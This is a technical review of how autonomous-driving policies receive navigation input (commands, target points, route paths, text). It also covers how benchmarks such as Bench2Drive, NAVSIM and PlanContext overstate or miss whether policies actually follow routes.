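Bench2Drive's controller sometimes replaces the policy's steering angle with a gentler one towards a point ahead. This was meant to steady the car on straight roads, but in some situations it happened in more than half of all frames. It can rescue a policy that is drifting off the road, and so hide the compounding errors that closed-loop tests are meant to expose. It can also cause a crash, because when the policy swerves sharply around a parked van, the controller may steer towards a point beyond the van instead.

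Aghajanzadeh and colleagues measured the effect by switching off the override for two policies, UniAD and VAD, on a ten-route subset of the benchmark. They also built a baseline that uses no sensor data, drives at a constant 5 metres per second and steers towards the target point.

| Policy | Default protocol | Without the override | Also with corrected target points |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 53.42 | 19.76 | 26.06 |
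| VAD | 52.37 | 52.49 | 59.32 |
| Blind baseline | 48.57 | – | – |

Much of UniAD's score had come from the controller, but little of VAD's had. A car that could not see anything scored within five points of both. Ten routes are too few for precise comparisons, but UniAD's fall from 53 to 20 is unlikely to be chance.

The correction in the last column concerns a mismatch between training and testing. In the training data, the target point was usually about 5 metres ahead of the car. During the test, the default route planner placed the point a median of 65 metres ahead for UniAD and moved it forward by tens of metres at a time. This also affects commands, because the software reads them from the same place on the route as the target point. The car might receive "turn right" too early, begin to turn, and then receive "straight" in the middle of the junction, a combination that never occurred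 in training.

Aghajanzadeh and colleagues fixed this with a planner that moves the target smoothly along the route and keeps it at least 4 metres ahead. This only partly solved the problem for VAD, which sometimes left its route, so the target ended up behind the car.

The override does not explain the high scores of SimLingo or TFv6, because only UniAD and VAD, of the eight models tested, pass their path to the default controller. We don't know whether mismatched target points affect the other six, because nobody has compared their training data with the test.

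The comfort score mostly measures how long a car stands still. Its code is written for ten measurements a second, but CARLA records twenty, and it compares values in degrees with limits in radians, so almost any movement counts as uncomfortable. Fixing these bugs was not enough, because a parked car still accumulated comfortable seconds. When Aghajanzadeh and colleagues scored comfort per stretch of road instead, its correlation with standing time fell from 0.97 to 0.06. The apparent conflict between comfort and a high driving score also disappeared when they compared policies at equal speed, though with eight policies they could have missed a weak conflict.

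### Familiar roads, unfamiliar situations

Bench2Drive mostly repeats the kinds of situation that policies were trained on. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) introduces a benchmark that tests policies when the situation changes but the road stays the same. It consists of 100 pairs of short routes in Town 13. One route in each pair contains a standard CARLA situation or an open road. The other has the same starting point, road and traffic but one unfamiliar element, such as an animal crossing the road instead of a pedestrian. SimLingo was trained in this town, so for that policy at least, the benchmark tests new situations rather than new places.

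*BLUE* (2026), a later paper on language in driving models, writes the main measure as

relative change = 100 × (score on changed routes − score on familiar routes) / score on familiar routes

Gerstenecker and colleagues tested seven learned policies, and a rule-based expert to confirm that the routes were solvable. These are the success rates, averaged over three runs:

| Policy | Familiar routes | Changed routes | Relative change |
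|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 39.1% | 31.4% | −19.7% |
| UniAD | 36.3% | 27.6% | −24.0% |
| Orion | 52.0% | 46.0% | −11.5% |
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% | −19.8% |
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% | −30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% | −22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0% | 58.0% | −31.8% |
| Rule-based expert | 97.0% | 95.3% | −1.8% |

The seven learned policies lost 22.8% of their success rate on average. A small relative loss can reflect poor performance on the familiar routes. Orion lost least, but it had already failed almost half of those routes. UniAD improved by 84% in one category because its score on the familiar versions was close to zero. Gerstenecker and colleagues therefore base their closer analysis on the four strongest policies: HiP-AD, SimLingo, TransFuser++ and PlanT 2.0.

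For these four, the harmonic mean of driving score and success rate, which is low if either is low, fell by only 7% when the car had to brake for something that looked unusual. The policies had evidently learned something general about slowing down for an object ahead, although they reacted better to deer and zebras than to pigs and crocodiles. They also mostly ignored harmless distractions, such as construction work beside the road.

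Steering around unfamiliar obstacles was much harder, and performance fell by 34%. When Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the warning sign from a construction site, TransFuser++'s score fell from 33 to 0, even though the rest of the obstacle remained. PlanT 2.0's score fell from 100 to 0 when they removed the traffic cones. PlanT receives the exact position of every object from the simulator, so poor vision cannot explain its failure. It had apparently learned to change lane when cones were present, rather than to avoid obstacles in general.

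The largest fall, 54%, came when the policies had rarely or never seen the right response. When trucks or hay bales blocked the entire road, the car only had to stop and wait for a minute, but the policies often drove on. When a small group of people walked along the lane, SimLingo hit them in 87% of cases. Its written commentary often mentioned a car or cyclist ahead that did not exist. No policy passed the test in which a wall, usually showing a photograph of a street, blocked the road. TransFuser++ failed even though its laser scanner measures distance directly.

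In 2019, policies struggled on crowded streets. The policies of 2026 handle ordinary CARLA traffic far better, and the main difficulty is now situations that the expert never demonstrated. Gerstenecker and colleagues did not test TFv6, the successor to TransFuser++, so it is unclear whether it would do as well in these situations as it does on Bench2Drive. They also caution that their results apply only to the simulator.

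### How much of the progress is due to the command?

Very little of the improvement since 2017 can come from the command, because the command has barely changed. Xie and colleagues list the navigation signal that each policy received on Bench2Drive. Among the policies that used plain commands, driving scores range from 42 for VAD to 87 for SafeDriveVLA, a 45-point difference that the type of command cannot explain.

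Some of the difference in scores may come from the expert each policy learned from. In Xie and colleagues' list, the command-conditioned policies that learned from an expert called Think2Drive score at most 78, while SimLingo and SafeDriveVLA, which learned from PDM-Lite, score 86 and 87. This is only a correlation, since the networks differ as well. Replacing the command with target points made little difference in the two models listed with each type of input. SimLingo's score fell from 86.1 to 85.1, and SafeDriveVLA's rose from 87.3 to 88.2.

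The amount of data alone is not a good explanation. SimLingo trained on about 215 hours of driving (3.1 million samples at four per second), and TFv6 trained on 73 hours.

Nguyen and colleagues give the best breakdown because they started from TransFuser++ and changed one thing at a time. The last row combines more varied data, more sensors and a larger image network.

| Change | Gain on Bench2Drive | Gain on 2 km routes |
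|---|---|---|
| Expert reacts only to what the policy can see | 1.4 | 11.5 |
| Redesigned navigation input | 4.4 | 8.1 |
| Data, sensors and network | 5.9 | 20 |
| Total | 11.7 | 40 |

By this count, the way the policy receives its route accounts for roughly a third of the gain on short routes and a fifth on long ones. These shares might differ if the changes were made in a different order. They also measure the effect of improving an existing navigation input. Removing that input would hurt performance far more, as the 2017 test of a network without commands showed.

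On the shortest routes, a policy can achieve a surprising amount with route information alone. The blind baseline, which had nothing else to steer by, earned a driving score of 48.57 and completed two of ten routes successfully. In Fail2Drive, by contrast, both routes in a pair follow the same road to the same goal, so the navigation signal could not have indicated to a policy that the situation was different.

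## What form should the navigation signal take?

A command such as "left" is one way to describe a route to a policy. A route planner stores the whole route as a line on a map, and the designer decides how much of that line to give the policy. At our T-junction, the planner could supply the word "left", an arrow towards the passenger's house, a point in the cross street, a line through the turn, or a sentence such as "turn left in 50 metres, then keep right".

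| Signal | What it specifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Command | The direction at the next junction | Which of two nearby side streets, which lane, when to start turning |
| Vector to the destination | Where the trip ends | Every turn on the way |
| Target point | One place the car should pass through | The path to that place and what comes after it |
| Route path | The line of the road for the next tens of metres | Speed, timing, and how to pass anything standing on the line |
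| Turn-by-turn text | The next manoeuvre, the distance to it, and often the one after | The exact shape of the turn |
| Free language | Whatever the passenger mentions | Whatever the passenger leaves out, and what the words refer to |

Giving the network a vector to the destination barely helped in the 2017 tests. A command such as "turn left" works much better, but a small set of commands can't cover every junction. If a roundabout has five exits and the planner can choose only among left, straight and right, at least two exits share a command.

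Words are more flexible, but their meaning depends on the scene. Renz and colleagues show two examples in which SimLingo received the same instruction to turn left. It planned the turn when it was just before a junction, but on a multi-lane road far from any junction it planned a move into the left lane, ready for a later turn. A human driver would probably understand the instruction the same way, but the policy has to infer its meaning from the image.

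### How target points hid poor lane recovery

By 2023, the leading policies in CARLA used target points instead of commands. The points lie in the centre of the lane, about 30 metres apart on average, and the policy receives the next point's position relative to the car.

These policies learned from fixed recordings, without the shifted images that Pomerleau and Nvidia had used to teach recovery from drift. Small steering errors should therefore have built up over routes of about 1.5 km until the car left the road, yet the cars completed most of their routes. Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023) set out to explain this in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*.

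Researchers retrained TransFuser, a widely used policy that combines a camera with a laser scanner, once with target points and once with commands. They also trained a command version with shifted and rotated images from a second simulated camera, which moved to a random position at every step. They tested the policies in two towns that were absent from the training data. A route deviation means the car took a wrong turn or strayed more than 30 metres from the route.

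| Signal | Shifted images | Driving score | Route completed | Route deviations per km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command | No | 32 | 56% | 0.86 |
| Command | Yes | 35 | 54% | 0.99 |
| Target point | No | 39 | 84% | 0.00 |

Each row averages three training runs. The 28-point gap in route completion is about 3.5 standard errors, but the 7-point gap in driving score is only about one. So target points clearly kept the car on its route, but the evidence that they improved its overall driving is weak.

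To see how the target points helped, Jaeger and colleagues forced the car out of its lane and looked at the path it planned next. The path bent towards the nearest target point, even though the policy had never trained on such a situation. In the recordings, the expert always drives through the target points, so the rule "steer at the point" fits the data well. The rule still works when the car drifts and the camera view becomes unfamiliar, and it brings the car back to the lane centre at every point. The policy was therefore relying on target points from the map to recover from drift.

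The same rule fails when the point is far away or round a corner. It works when the car has drifted one metre to the right and the next point is ten metres ahead in the lane centre, because heading straight for the point means turning only about 6 degrees to the left. But if the car is 20 metres short of our T-junction and the next point is 15 metres down the street to the left, the direct line to that point is 37 degrees to the left, across the oncoming lane and the garden on the corner.

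Jaeger and colleagues found cases of this at night in one of the test towns. TransFuser and another policy, TCP, planned paths that skewed towards a point beyond a bend, and both drove into the opposing lane.

TransFuser also draws an overhead map of the road as an extra training task, and this map was quite accurate in the scene where the car cut the corner. The network had therefore located the road, but the part that planned the path made little use of that information. Jaeger and colleagues suspected global average pooling, which averages each image feature over the whole scene and so discards its location. They replaced it with a transformer decoder, which can look up features at each of 64 positions around the car, and then added shifted images.

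| Version with target points | Driving score | Route completed | Collisions with static objects per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average pooling | 39 | 84% | 1.04 |
| Transformer decoder | 43 | 93% | 0.55 |
| Transformer decoder and shifted images | 49 | 90% | 0.10 |

In CARLA, static objects such as poles stand only outside the lanes, so the last column is a good measure of lane keeping. The original policy hit something beside the road about once per kilometre without registering a route deviation, a problem that can't be seen from route completion alone. The two changes together cut these collisions to a tenth, which is more convincing than the rise in driving score of about 1.4 standard errors.

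These experiments did not test every way a target point can affect a policy. The cars stayed below 35 km/h, and the lanes had no obstacles, so nothing blocked the way to a target point.

### One point is less than the expert knew

Nguyen and colleagues started from TransFuser++, which already had the transformer decoder, and still found the shortcut. They attribute part of it to *intent asymmetry*. The expert program plans with the full route as a dense line, but the student that imitates it receives only a single target point, which doesn't account for manoeuvres with several steps.

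An expert may move into the left lane because it has to turn left after the next point. The student's input shows only that the point is in the neighbouring lane, so the simplest rule it can learn is to drive towards the point. In tests, a student trained this way steered aggressively towards points in adjacent lanes, ignoring the traffic there, and towards points inside obstacles. When the point was far away or behind the car, as can happen in a roundabout, the planned path broke into disconnected pieces. These failures occurred even in clear weather with little traffic, so poor visibility did not cause them.

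Target points can end up in unusual positions fairly often. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found that with Bench2Drive's original route planner, the target point was behind the car in 13.7% of UniAD's frames.

Nguyen and colleagues also blame where the target point entered the network. In TransFuser++, a large decoder first planned the path from the scene. A much smaller recurrent network with 64 hidden units then refined the path, starting from the target point. Because the point came in after most of the processing, the small network could do little except pull the path towards it. The point also affected only the steering, not the speed. This did no harm during training, because the expert was always on its route and its speed always suited its steering. Once the student left the route, however, it could steer hard towards the point at a speed chosen for driving straight.

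The revised model dropped the small network and supplied the target point alongside the scene features, so that the decoder could process both together. A separate change replaced the single point with the previous, current and next points. The model also switched to the next point sooner, because a point two or three metres ahead contains almost no information about the route.

| Navigation input | Driving score, 2 km routes | Driving score, Bench2Drive |
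|---|---|---|
| One point, entering late | 34.1 | 84.9 |
| One point, entering with the scene | 40.7 | 87.3 |
| Three points, entering with the scene | 42.1 | 89.3 |

All three versions learned from the same recordings by the modified expert, so the differences in the table don't come from better demonstrations, additional data or extra sensors. On the long routes, moving the input accounted for 6.6 of the 8.1 points gained. The three-point version added a further 1.4, which is well within the variation between training runs. On Bench2Drive, it added 2.0 points and the runs varied by less than half a point, so that gain looks real, though part of it could come from the earlier switching.

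The redesign increased route deviations because the car no longer steered sharply back towards the target point after leaving its route. The old shortcut had provided this recovery, and imitating an expert that never leaves the route did not teach the car to recover. Nguyen and colleagues suggest using closed-loop training for this.

SimLingo's results seem to contradict the idea that target points matter so much. Renz and colleagues randomly switched between commands and pairs of target points during training, and the policy drove about equally well with either. They conclude that it did not need the target-point shortcut. One possible reason is that they trained it on images shifted by up to 1.5 metres and rotated by up to 20 degrees. But training on shifted images did not improve route completion for the command-conditioned TransFuser.

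Route length is probably a better explanation for SimLingo's near-tie. Bench2Drive's routes are a tenth as long as those Jaeger and colleagues used, so a car has little time to drift and few turns to miss. Target points on the newer CARLA routes can also be up to 200 metres apart instead of 50, which makes them less useful as lane markers. SimLingo's result shows that a command can be enough on a short route, but not that it would be enough over several kilometres.

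### Commands with the wrong label

In the 2017 experiments, the driver pressed a button to record each command. Large datasets from real roads usually have no such record, so developers work out the command afterwards from where the car went over the next few seconds or metres. *Unveiling the Surprising Efficacy of Navigation Understanding in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Hua, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows two ways this method goes wrong.

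In one recording, a car goes straight on through a roundabout, but the labelling rule wrongly labels this a left turn because the car moves sideways to get round the island. In another, the driver changes lane well in advance to prepare for a turn at a distant junction. The turn lies beyond the rule's window, so the label is "go forward" even though the recorded path moves across the road.

A policy that learns the roundabout label correctly will take "left" to mean carrying on to the far side, so a passenger who wants the exit on the left has no way to ask for it. The lane change has the same problem as the T-junction, because two drivers with the same view and the same label do different things.

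Hua and colleagues replaced the command with a path of points along the road centrelines for the next 40 metres and a short text like the instructions in a phone's navigation app. The text gives the current action with its distance and time, the action after that and, where needed, a hint such as "enter the left-turn lane". There are eight possible actions, including keeping left, making a U-turn and entering a roundabout. They used a large vision-language model to label the actions from the route and the camera images, so the labels no longer depend on a simple rule about sideways movement, though the model can also make mistakes.

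They then compared the signals on NAVSIM. The last column is drivable area compliance, the part of the PDM score that drops to zero if the car leaves the road.

| Signal | PDM score | Drivable area compliance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.9 | 95.1 |
| Command | 86.1 | 95.3 |
| Turn-by-turn text | 86.4 | 95.2 |
| Two path points, 20 m apart | 86.4 | 95.1 |
| Two path points and text | 87.6 | 96.1 |
| Four path points, 10 m apart | 87.7 | 96.6 |
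| Four path points and text | 88.2 | 96.5 |
| Eight path points, 5 m apart | 87.2 | 96.2 |
| Eight path points and text | 87.6 | 96.6 |

Compared with no navigation signal, the command raises the score by only 0.2 points, four path points raise it by 1.8, and the path with text raises it by 2.3. More path points are not always better, and Hua and colleagues think that eight tie the policy too closely to the path when it needs to avoid an obstacle. That is plausible, but they report no variation between training runs, and a score difference of half a point could easily disappear if they retrained the networks.

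The 0.2 points do not mean that commands are nearly useless, because NAVSIM does not directly check whether the car took the commanded turn. Hua and colleagues themselves found that even false commands hardly change TransFuser's score. The benchmark can therefore measure little of the value of a signal whose main purpose is to choose the turn.

### Does a route path give away part of the answer?

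Although the benchmark largely ignores the route, the path may have raised the score by helping the car stay within the drivable area (last column). Drivable area compliance multiplies the rest of the PDM score, so its rise from 95.1 to 96.6 would by itself lift the score from 85.9 to about 87.3, which is 1.4 of the 1.8 points gained with the four-point path. When Hua and colleagues gave TransFuser their combined signal, its compliance rose from 92.8 to 94.5, enough to account for the whole increase in its score from 84.0 to 85.5.

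These are rough calculations from averages, but they suggest that the path mostly helped the policy stay on the road, which it is supposed to do with its camera. The image already shows the road's curve and edges, and a path along the centreline supplies much of the same information. The signal has to convey intention, such as whether to take the left street or the right one.

The navigation signal leaks the most information about the correct path where driving is easiest. On an open road, a careful driver stays close to the middle of the lane, so a line derived from the map is already close to the correct path. The PDM score also measures progress along a centreline.

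Hua and colleagues added "substantial noise" to the path, both to imitate errors in the car's estimated position and to limit how much the policy could gain from privileged information. They do not state the size or form of the noise, so it is hard to judge how much of that information it hides.

Suppose each of the four points has an independent sideways error with a standard deviation of one metre. The average of the four errors then has a standard deviation of half a metre, so a network can locate the line more accurately from all four points than from any one. If the whole path shifts together, as it would with an error in the car's position, averaging doesn't help. But the path keeps its exact shape, so the policy can still infer how sharply the road bends.

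A direct test would be to train a version with the path but without a camera. If it scored nearly as well, most of the performance would come from the path. The comparison of signals includes no such version. There is some reason for concern, because a blind baseline that only steered toward the target point got a respectable score on Bench2Drive.

The text may also leak information about the future. Hua and colleagues calculated the time attached to each action from the current speed and the recorded future path. A navigation app can estimate when the car will reach a turn, but it cannot predict how long the driver will wait for a gap in the traffic. If the calculation includes such waits, the text contains information that no planner could supply on the road.

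The path is still a legitimate input. Hua and colleagues point out that navigation services already provide both a route line and turn-by-turn instructions, and a car should use any reliable information it has. But a score achieved with a path measures the policy and the map together, so a policy that scores 88.2 with a path is not necessarily better at driving than one that scores 86.1 with a command.

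A path could also make some manoeuvres harder. SNG-VLA, the policy that Hua and colleagues built around their signal, averages 38.1% across five driving skills on Bench2Drive, while another policy, DriveTransformer, averages 38.6%. But SNG-VLA succeeds in only 11% of overtaking situations, against 35% for DriveTransformer, although it is much better at merging (34% against 18%). A car has to leave the line it otherwise follows to overtake, so SNG-VLA may be keeping too close to its path. The two networks differ in many other ways, so these results are only weak evidence for that explanation.

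### What released systems accept

Some released driving systems use signals very close to the 2017 command. openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system from comma.ai, has an input called "desire", which covers manoeuvres such as lane changes and turns. comma.ai also tried giving the driving policy information from a map. *A drive to Taco Bell* describes an early version, in which a separate network turned a picture of the map, with the route drawn on it, into a list of numbers for the policy. The company compared this list to the desire input but considered it "much richer in context". A later version added navigation instructions as a row of 50 entries, one for every 20 metres from 500 metres behind the car to 500 metres ahead.

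In *openpilot 0.9.7* (2024), comma.ai stopped giving its driving model a detailed picture of the route because the model still could not reliably carry out the manoeuvres required. Better navigation input does not replace the skill of turning, which the model has to learn from examples or practice.

In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) worked with a later openpilot model, which accepts no route and can't turn at intersections. For a baseline test in AlpaSim, NVIDIA's simulator built from recordings of real streets, they had to pass the benchmark's navigation commands to the model as its turn desire. The car scored zero in 247 of 433 scenes.

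Gao and colleagues then added a small network that supplies the policy with up to 40 route points, from 6 metres behind the car to 72 metres ahead, along with a turn command and the car's recent motion. After further training on human driving alone, the number of scenes with a score of zero fell to 91. Because the new inputs and the further training were introduced together, this result doesn't show how much the route contributed. They also removed the route from a quarter of the training samples, which should stop the policy from depending on it completely.

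NVIDIA chose language for the navigation signal in its Alpamayo models. The first model had no text-guided planning, according to NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026). NVIDIA's *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs* (2026) explains that version 1.5 added driving commands in ordinary language, such as "turn left in 200m". NVIDIA's Matt Cragun told Radiance Fields, in *Inside NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5, NuRec, and AlpaDreams*, that many developers had asked for this because they could not deploy the model without a way to guide it. Although the model is large and was trained on tens of thousands of hours of video, it still needed navigation commands, the input that Codevilla and colleagues had added in 2017.

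NVIDIA's current model also takes navigation instructions as text. Its model card, *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026), lists camera images, text and the car's recent motion as inputs, with no separate field for a route or map. NVIDIA's developer tutorial describes the simulator set-up as "language-only navigation, not waypoint commands".

NVIDIA's Alpamayo models run in data centres rather than in cars. NVIDIA intends developers to use them as teachers for smaller networks that fit in a vehicle. Neither the model card nor the tutorial specifies how to feed the route into the smaller network, so Alpamayo's text input is not evidence that production cars navigate by text.

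### When the map is wrong

The more geometry a signal contains, the more the car depends on an accurate map and estimate of its own position. Suppose the position estimate is wrong by two metres. If the error is along the road, a command arrives two metres early or late, which is a fifth of a second at 10 metres per second. If the error is sideways, the command does not change, but a target point or path moves two metres to the side, which puts it outside a lane 3.5 metres wide.

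Pomerleau's van had this trouble with mapped turns in 1991, and Jaeger and colleagues warn that modern policies may have it too. A policy that relies on CARLA's exact target points to get back into its lane may not have such exact points on a real street.

The map can also be out of date. If roadworks have closed half of the cross street at our T-junction, the command "left" is still correct, and the policy has to use its camera to steer around the barrier. A path from last year's map, however, runs straight through the barrier. The policy could ignore that path, but it learns to do so only if its training includes wrong paths. In most logs the expert follows the path, so the policy gets few examples of when to rely on the camera instead.

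A designer can reduce this dependence by spacing the points widely, withholding them from some training samples, and adding errors as large as those of the car's real positioning system. Each measure removes some of the help that raised the benchmark scores. The policy must then find more of the road itself, so a car that uses a coarse signal needs better perception and recovery from drift than one that follows a precise line.

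## Does a good benchmark score show that the policy uses the command?

Hua and colleagues tested TransFuser on NAVSIM with missing and false commands, and its score did not fall.

| Command | PDM score | Ego progress | Drivable area compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 84.0 | 79.2 | 92.8 |
| None | 84.4 | 78.7 | 93.5 |
| Random | 84.7 | 79.2 | 93.4 |
| Always left | 84.3 | 79.2 | 93.4 |
| Always right | 84.4 | 78.9 | 93.5 |
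| Always forward | 84.2 | 78.9 | 93.2 |

The version with random commands has the highest PDM score and the one with true commands has the lowest. Hua and colleagues conclude that current end-to-end systems do not really understand or use navigation information, but these scores are not enough to support such a broad claim.

### Were the networks retrained?

If Hua and colleagues gave false commands to a policy that was already trained, a steady score would suggest that the policy ignores its commands. If they trained a new network for each row, the steady score means only that having the command does little to raise a NAVSIM score.

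Hua and colleagues don't state outright whether they retrained the network, but it is more likely that they did. They write that they modified the input commands, which fits both readings, but also that all results came from "identical training parameters", which suggests a separate training run for each row. In another test, they changed the command for the officially released TransFuser without retraining it, and the planned path changed. At a roundabout where the human driver had gone left, the command "right" produced a right turn against the traffic. Without retraining, a network that reacts like this should leave the road more often when every scene comes with the command "right", but in the table it leaves the road slightly less often.

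A network trained with "left" in every scene can't learn anything from the command, because the command never varies. It can't learn anything from random commands either. On this reading, the last five rows are separate training runs of the same experiment, TransFuser without a usable command.

The first row matches a published result in every component. In *NAVSIM*, Dauner and colleagues trained TransFuser with three different random seeds and got 83.3, 84.0 and 84.4. Those runs average 83.9, while the five runs without a usable command average 84.4. The difference is about 1.2 standard errors, so there is no good evidence that true commands lower the score. Ego progress, the only part of the score that depends on the route, averages 78.9 with true commands and 79.0 without.

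### Why the score hardly depends on the command

NAVSIM's designers removed most of the easy scenes, but a difficult scene, such as a sharp bend, may not offer a choice of route. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) searched NAVSIM's test set for their benchmark, *PlanContext*, and kept 334 clear cases in which a different route branched off within two seconds. The full set has 12,146 scenes, according to *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026), so these cases come from less than 3% of it.

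Suppose a policy without commands takes the wrong branch in half of these cases and loses all its credit for progress, which is 5/12 of the points. Its average score would then fall by about 0.6 points, roughly the standard deviation across TransFuser's three training runs. Li, Gao and colleagues discarded ambiguous scenes, so the true number of choices is higher, but twice as many would lower the score by only about one point.

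The car's motion can also reveal the turn, because a car that has begun to turn is accelerating sideways. When Dauner and colleagues withheld the car's speed and acceleration, TransFuser scored 81.8, which is 1.5 to 2.6 points below the three full versions. The motion inputs therefore affect the score more than the command does. Testing whether the policy uses them in place of the command would require repeating the false-command test without them, which Hua and colleagues did not do.

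Finally, a wrong route barely affects the formula's score. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) points out that NAVSIM's first version calculates compliance with the driving direction but gives it zero weight, so even driving against the traffic is not penalised. TransFuser would therefore have lost no points for the direction of its wrong-way turn at the roundabout.

### The shortcut through the car's own motion

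A policy can score well on nuScenes using little more than the car's own motion. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) introduced AD-MLP, a network that matched the best displacement errors on the benchmark without any images. It receives only 21 numbers: the car's last four positions and headings, its velocity and acceleration, and a command. From these it predicts the next three seconds of driving.

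| Network | Average distance from the recorded path |
|---|---|
| AD-MLP, past positions only | 0.97 m |
| AD-MLP, with acceleration | 0.49 m |
| AD-MLP, with acceleration and velocity | 0.35 m |
| AD-MLP, with acceleration, velocity and command | 0.29 m |
| UniAD, with cameras | 1.03 m |
| VAD, with cameras | 0.37 m |

The command in the fourth row reveals part of the answer, because it is "left" or "right" if the recorded car moves more than two metres to that side in the next three seconds, and "straight" otherwise. NAVSIM avoids this by taking its commands from the map. Zhai and colleagues call their network an "impractical toy" and use it only to criticise the test.

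In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023), Li, Yu and colleagues also removed the past positions, because a human driver had produced them. The network's average error was still only 0.35 m, which they attribute partly to how much of nuScenes is straight driving.

They then tested a version of VAD that receives both camera images and the car's motion. Blank images raised its average displacement error only from 0.37 to 0.46 m, while halving the speed reading with the images intact raised it to 3.19 m. VAD used its cameras a little, mainly to stay on the road. With blank images, the share of its planned paths that hit a kerb rose from 2.5% to 3.7%. The displacement error mostly hides this change.

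This is the same kind of causal confusion as the inertia problem. Continuing the current motion is usually right in a recording, but a policy that drives has to begin each turn itself. Hua and colleagues list AD-MLP with a success rate of 0% and a driving score of 18 on Bench2Drive.

More varied recordings can expose this failure without a closed-loop test. On Bench2Drive's own recordings, AD-MLP's error is 3.64 m, compared with 0.73 m for UniAD. On *DriveE2E* (2025), a benchmark with a wider range of manoeuvres than nuScenes, AD-MLP had the largest open-loop error of the five policies tested and also drove worst.

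NAVSIM weakens the shortcut but does not remove it. A network that receives only the car's speed, acceleration and command scores 65.6, compared with 20.6 for a car that keeps a constant speed and heading.

When the command matches the turn the human driver has begun, a policy that continues the car's motion looks the same as one that follows the command. To tell them apart, a tester has to change the command and keep everything else the same.

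### PlanContext

Li, Gao and colleagues tested 23 published driving models by changing only the command. Each model planned the next four seconds twice from the same images and the same record of the car's motion, once with the original command and once with a *counterfactual command*, which the human driver had not followed. The researchers built 9,561 of these input pairs from 5,911 NAVSIM scenes.

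A changed command should not always change the car's plan. Suppose the command at our T-junction changes from "left" to "right". If the car is about to enter the junction, it should go right. If the junction is still six seconds away, it should continue along the street for now. If the car is already well into the left turn, swinging back across the junction would be dangerous. The benchmark therefore sorts the pairs by what the car should do.

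| Situation | Right response | Pairs | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new route branches off within 2 seconds | Follow | 334 | 10.0% |
| The new route branches off in 4.5 to 8 seconds | Wait | 251 | 62.9% |
| No road or lane leads in the new direction | Reject | 5,285 | 73.3% |
| The car is at least 5 m past the split | Reject | 580 | 35.0% |
| A neighbouring lane is within reach | Follow | 2,716 | 0.5% |
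| The car is already moving sideways between lanes | Preserve the manoeuvre | 395 | 85.5% |

Li, Gao and colleagues estimated the times from the recorded car's speed. They left out routes between 2 and 4.5 seconds away, where either following or waiting could be reasonable.

The benchmark has five scores:

- The *Navigation Action Score*, or follow score, is the success rate when the new route branches off within two seconds.
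- The *Context Preservation Score*, or hold-back score, is the average of three success rates: the one for waiting and the two for rejecting.
- The *Navigation Context Score* combines them as √(follow score × hold-back score).
- The *Lane Adaptation Score* is the success rate for moving into a neighbouring lane.
- The *Maneuver Continuity Score* is the success rate for preserving a manoeuvre.

The square root matters because a policy can get a high hold-back score by ignoring every command. DynVLA Stage 2, for example, has a hold-back score of 64.54 and a follow score of 0. An ordinary average would give it about 32, but its combined score is 0.

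| Model | PDM score | Follow score | Hold-back score | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OneVL | 88.92 | 22.46 | 68.79 | 39.30 |
| DrivoR | 93.96 | 19.76 | 61.23 | 34.78 |
| TransFuser | 83.39 | 13.77 | 52.98 | 27.01 |
| DiffusionDrive | 88.05 | 3.29 | 65.44 | 14.68 |
| StateMLP | 65.52 | 15.57 | 8.68 | 11.63 |
| CLOVER | 94.48 | 0.60 | 57.35 | 5.86 |

OneVL has the highest follow score of all 23 models, but it succeeded in only 75 of the 334 cases. DrivoR and CLOVER have PDM scores half a point apart on NAVSIM, but DrivoR took the new route correctly 66 times and CLOVER only twice.

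StateMLP is the network without a camera that scores about 65 on NAVSIM. It succeeded in 52 of the follow cases, nearly five times as many as DiffusionDrive, because its plan depends heavily on the command. But it can't detect whether there is a road to turn into, so it also turns when it shouldn't. A high follow score alone therefore doesn't prove that a policy takes the junction into account.

TransFuser took the new route correctly in 46 cases, so the released version uses its command at least some of the time. The false-command test did not show this, which is further evidence that the scores stayed steady because the networks were retrained and the scoring formula barely depends on the route.

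### Do better scores go with worse obedience?

The evidence that policies that drive better follow commands less closely depends on which scenes the PDM scores come from. Li, Gao and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.54 between the combined score and the PDM score when both use the same scenes. With PDM scores from the full NAVSIM test set, the correlation calculated from their published results is −0.02.

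The two figures differ because the models fall into two groups. Eight of them, including CLOVER, have nearly the same PDM score on the PlanContext scenes as on the full set, and none of the eight has a follow score above 1.8. The other fifteen score 7 to 12 points lower on the PlanContext scenes, even with the original command. DrivoR, for example, falls from 93.96 to 83.56.

Li, Gao and colleagues do not explain this split. The selected scenes may be harder for policies that use the command. The test may also supply the command in a slightly different form from the one these fifteen models normally receive, which would not affect a policy that ignores it. In that case, the models' true follow scores would be higher than the published ones. Until someone checks this, it is safer to conclude that the PDM score and obedience are unrelated than that they conflict.

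### Why so few plans succeed

The success criterion is strict. Suppose the human driver turned left at the T-junction and the new command is "right". To succeed, a model has to meet all of these conditions:

- With the original command, its path ends on the left-hand street.
- With the new command, its path ends on the right-hand street.
- With the new command, the whole car, 5.18 m long and 2.30 m wide, stays inside the permitted road area at all eight points of the plan, with a margin of 35 cm.
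- The new plan passes every safety check, covering collisions, the drivable area, driving direction, traffic lights, time to collision and comfort.

The appendix gives the pass rate for each part of the criterion, pooled over all 23 models, for the cases where the new route was immediately available.

| Condition | Plans that pass |
|---|---|
| The path ends on the new route | 44.9% |
| The whole car stays in the permitted area | 19.5% |
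| The plan passes the safety checks | 66.1% |
| All three | 11.4% |
| All three, and the response to both commands is correct | 10.0% |

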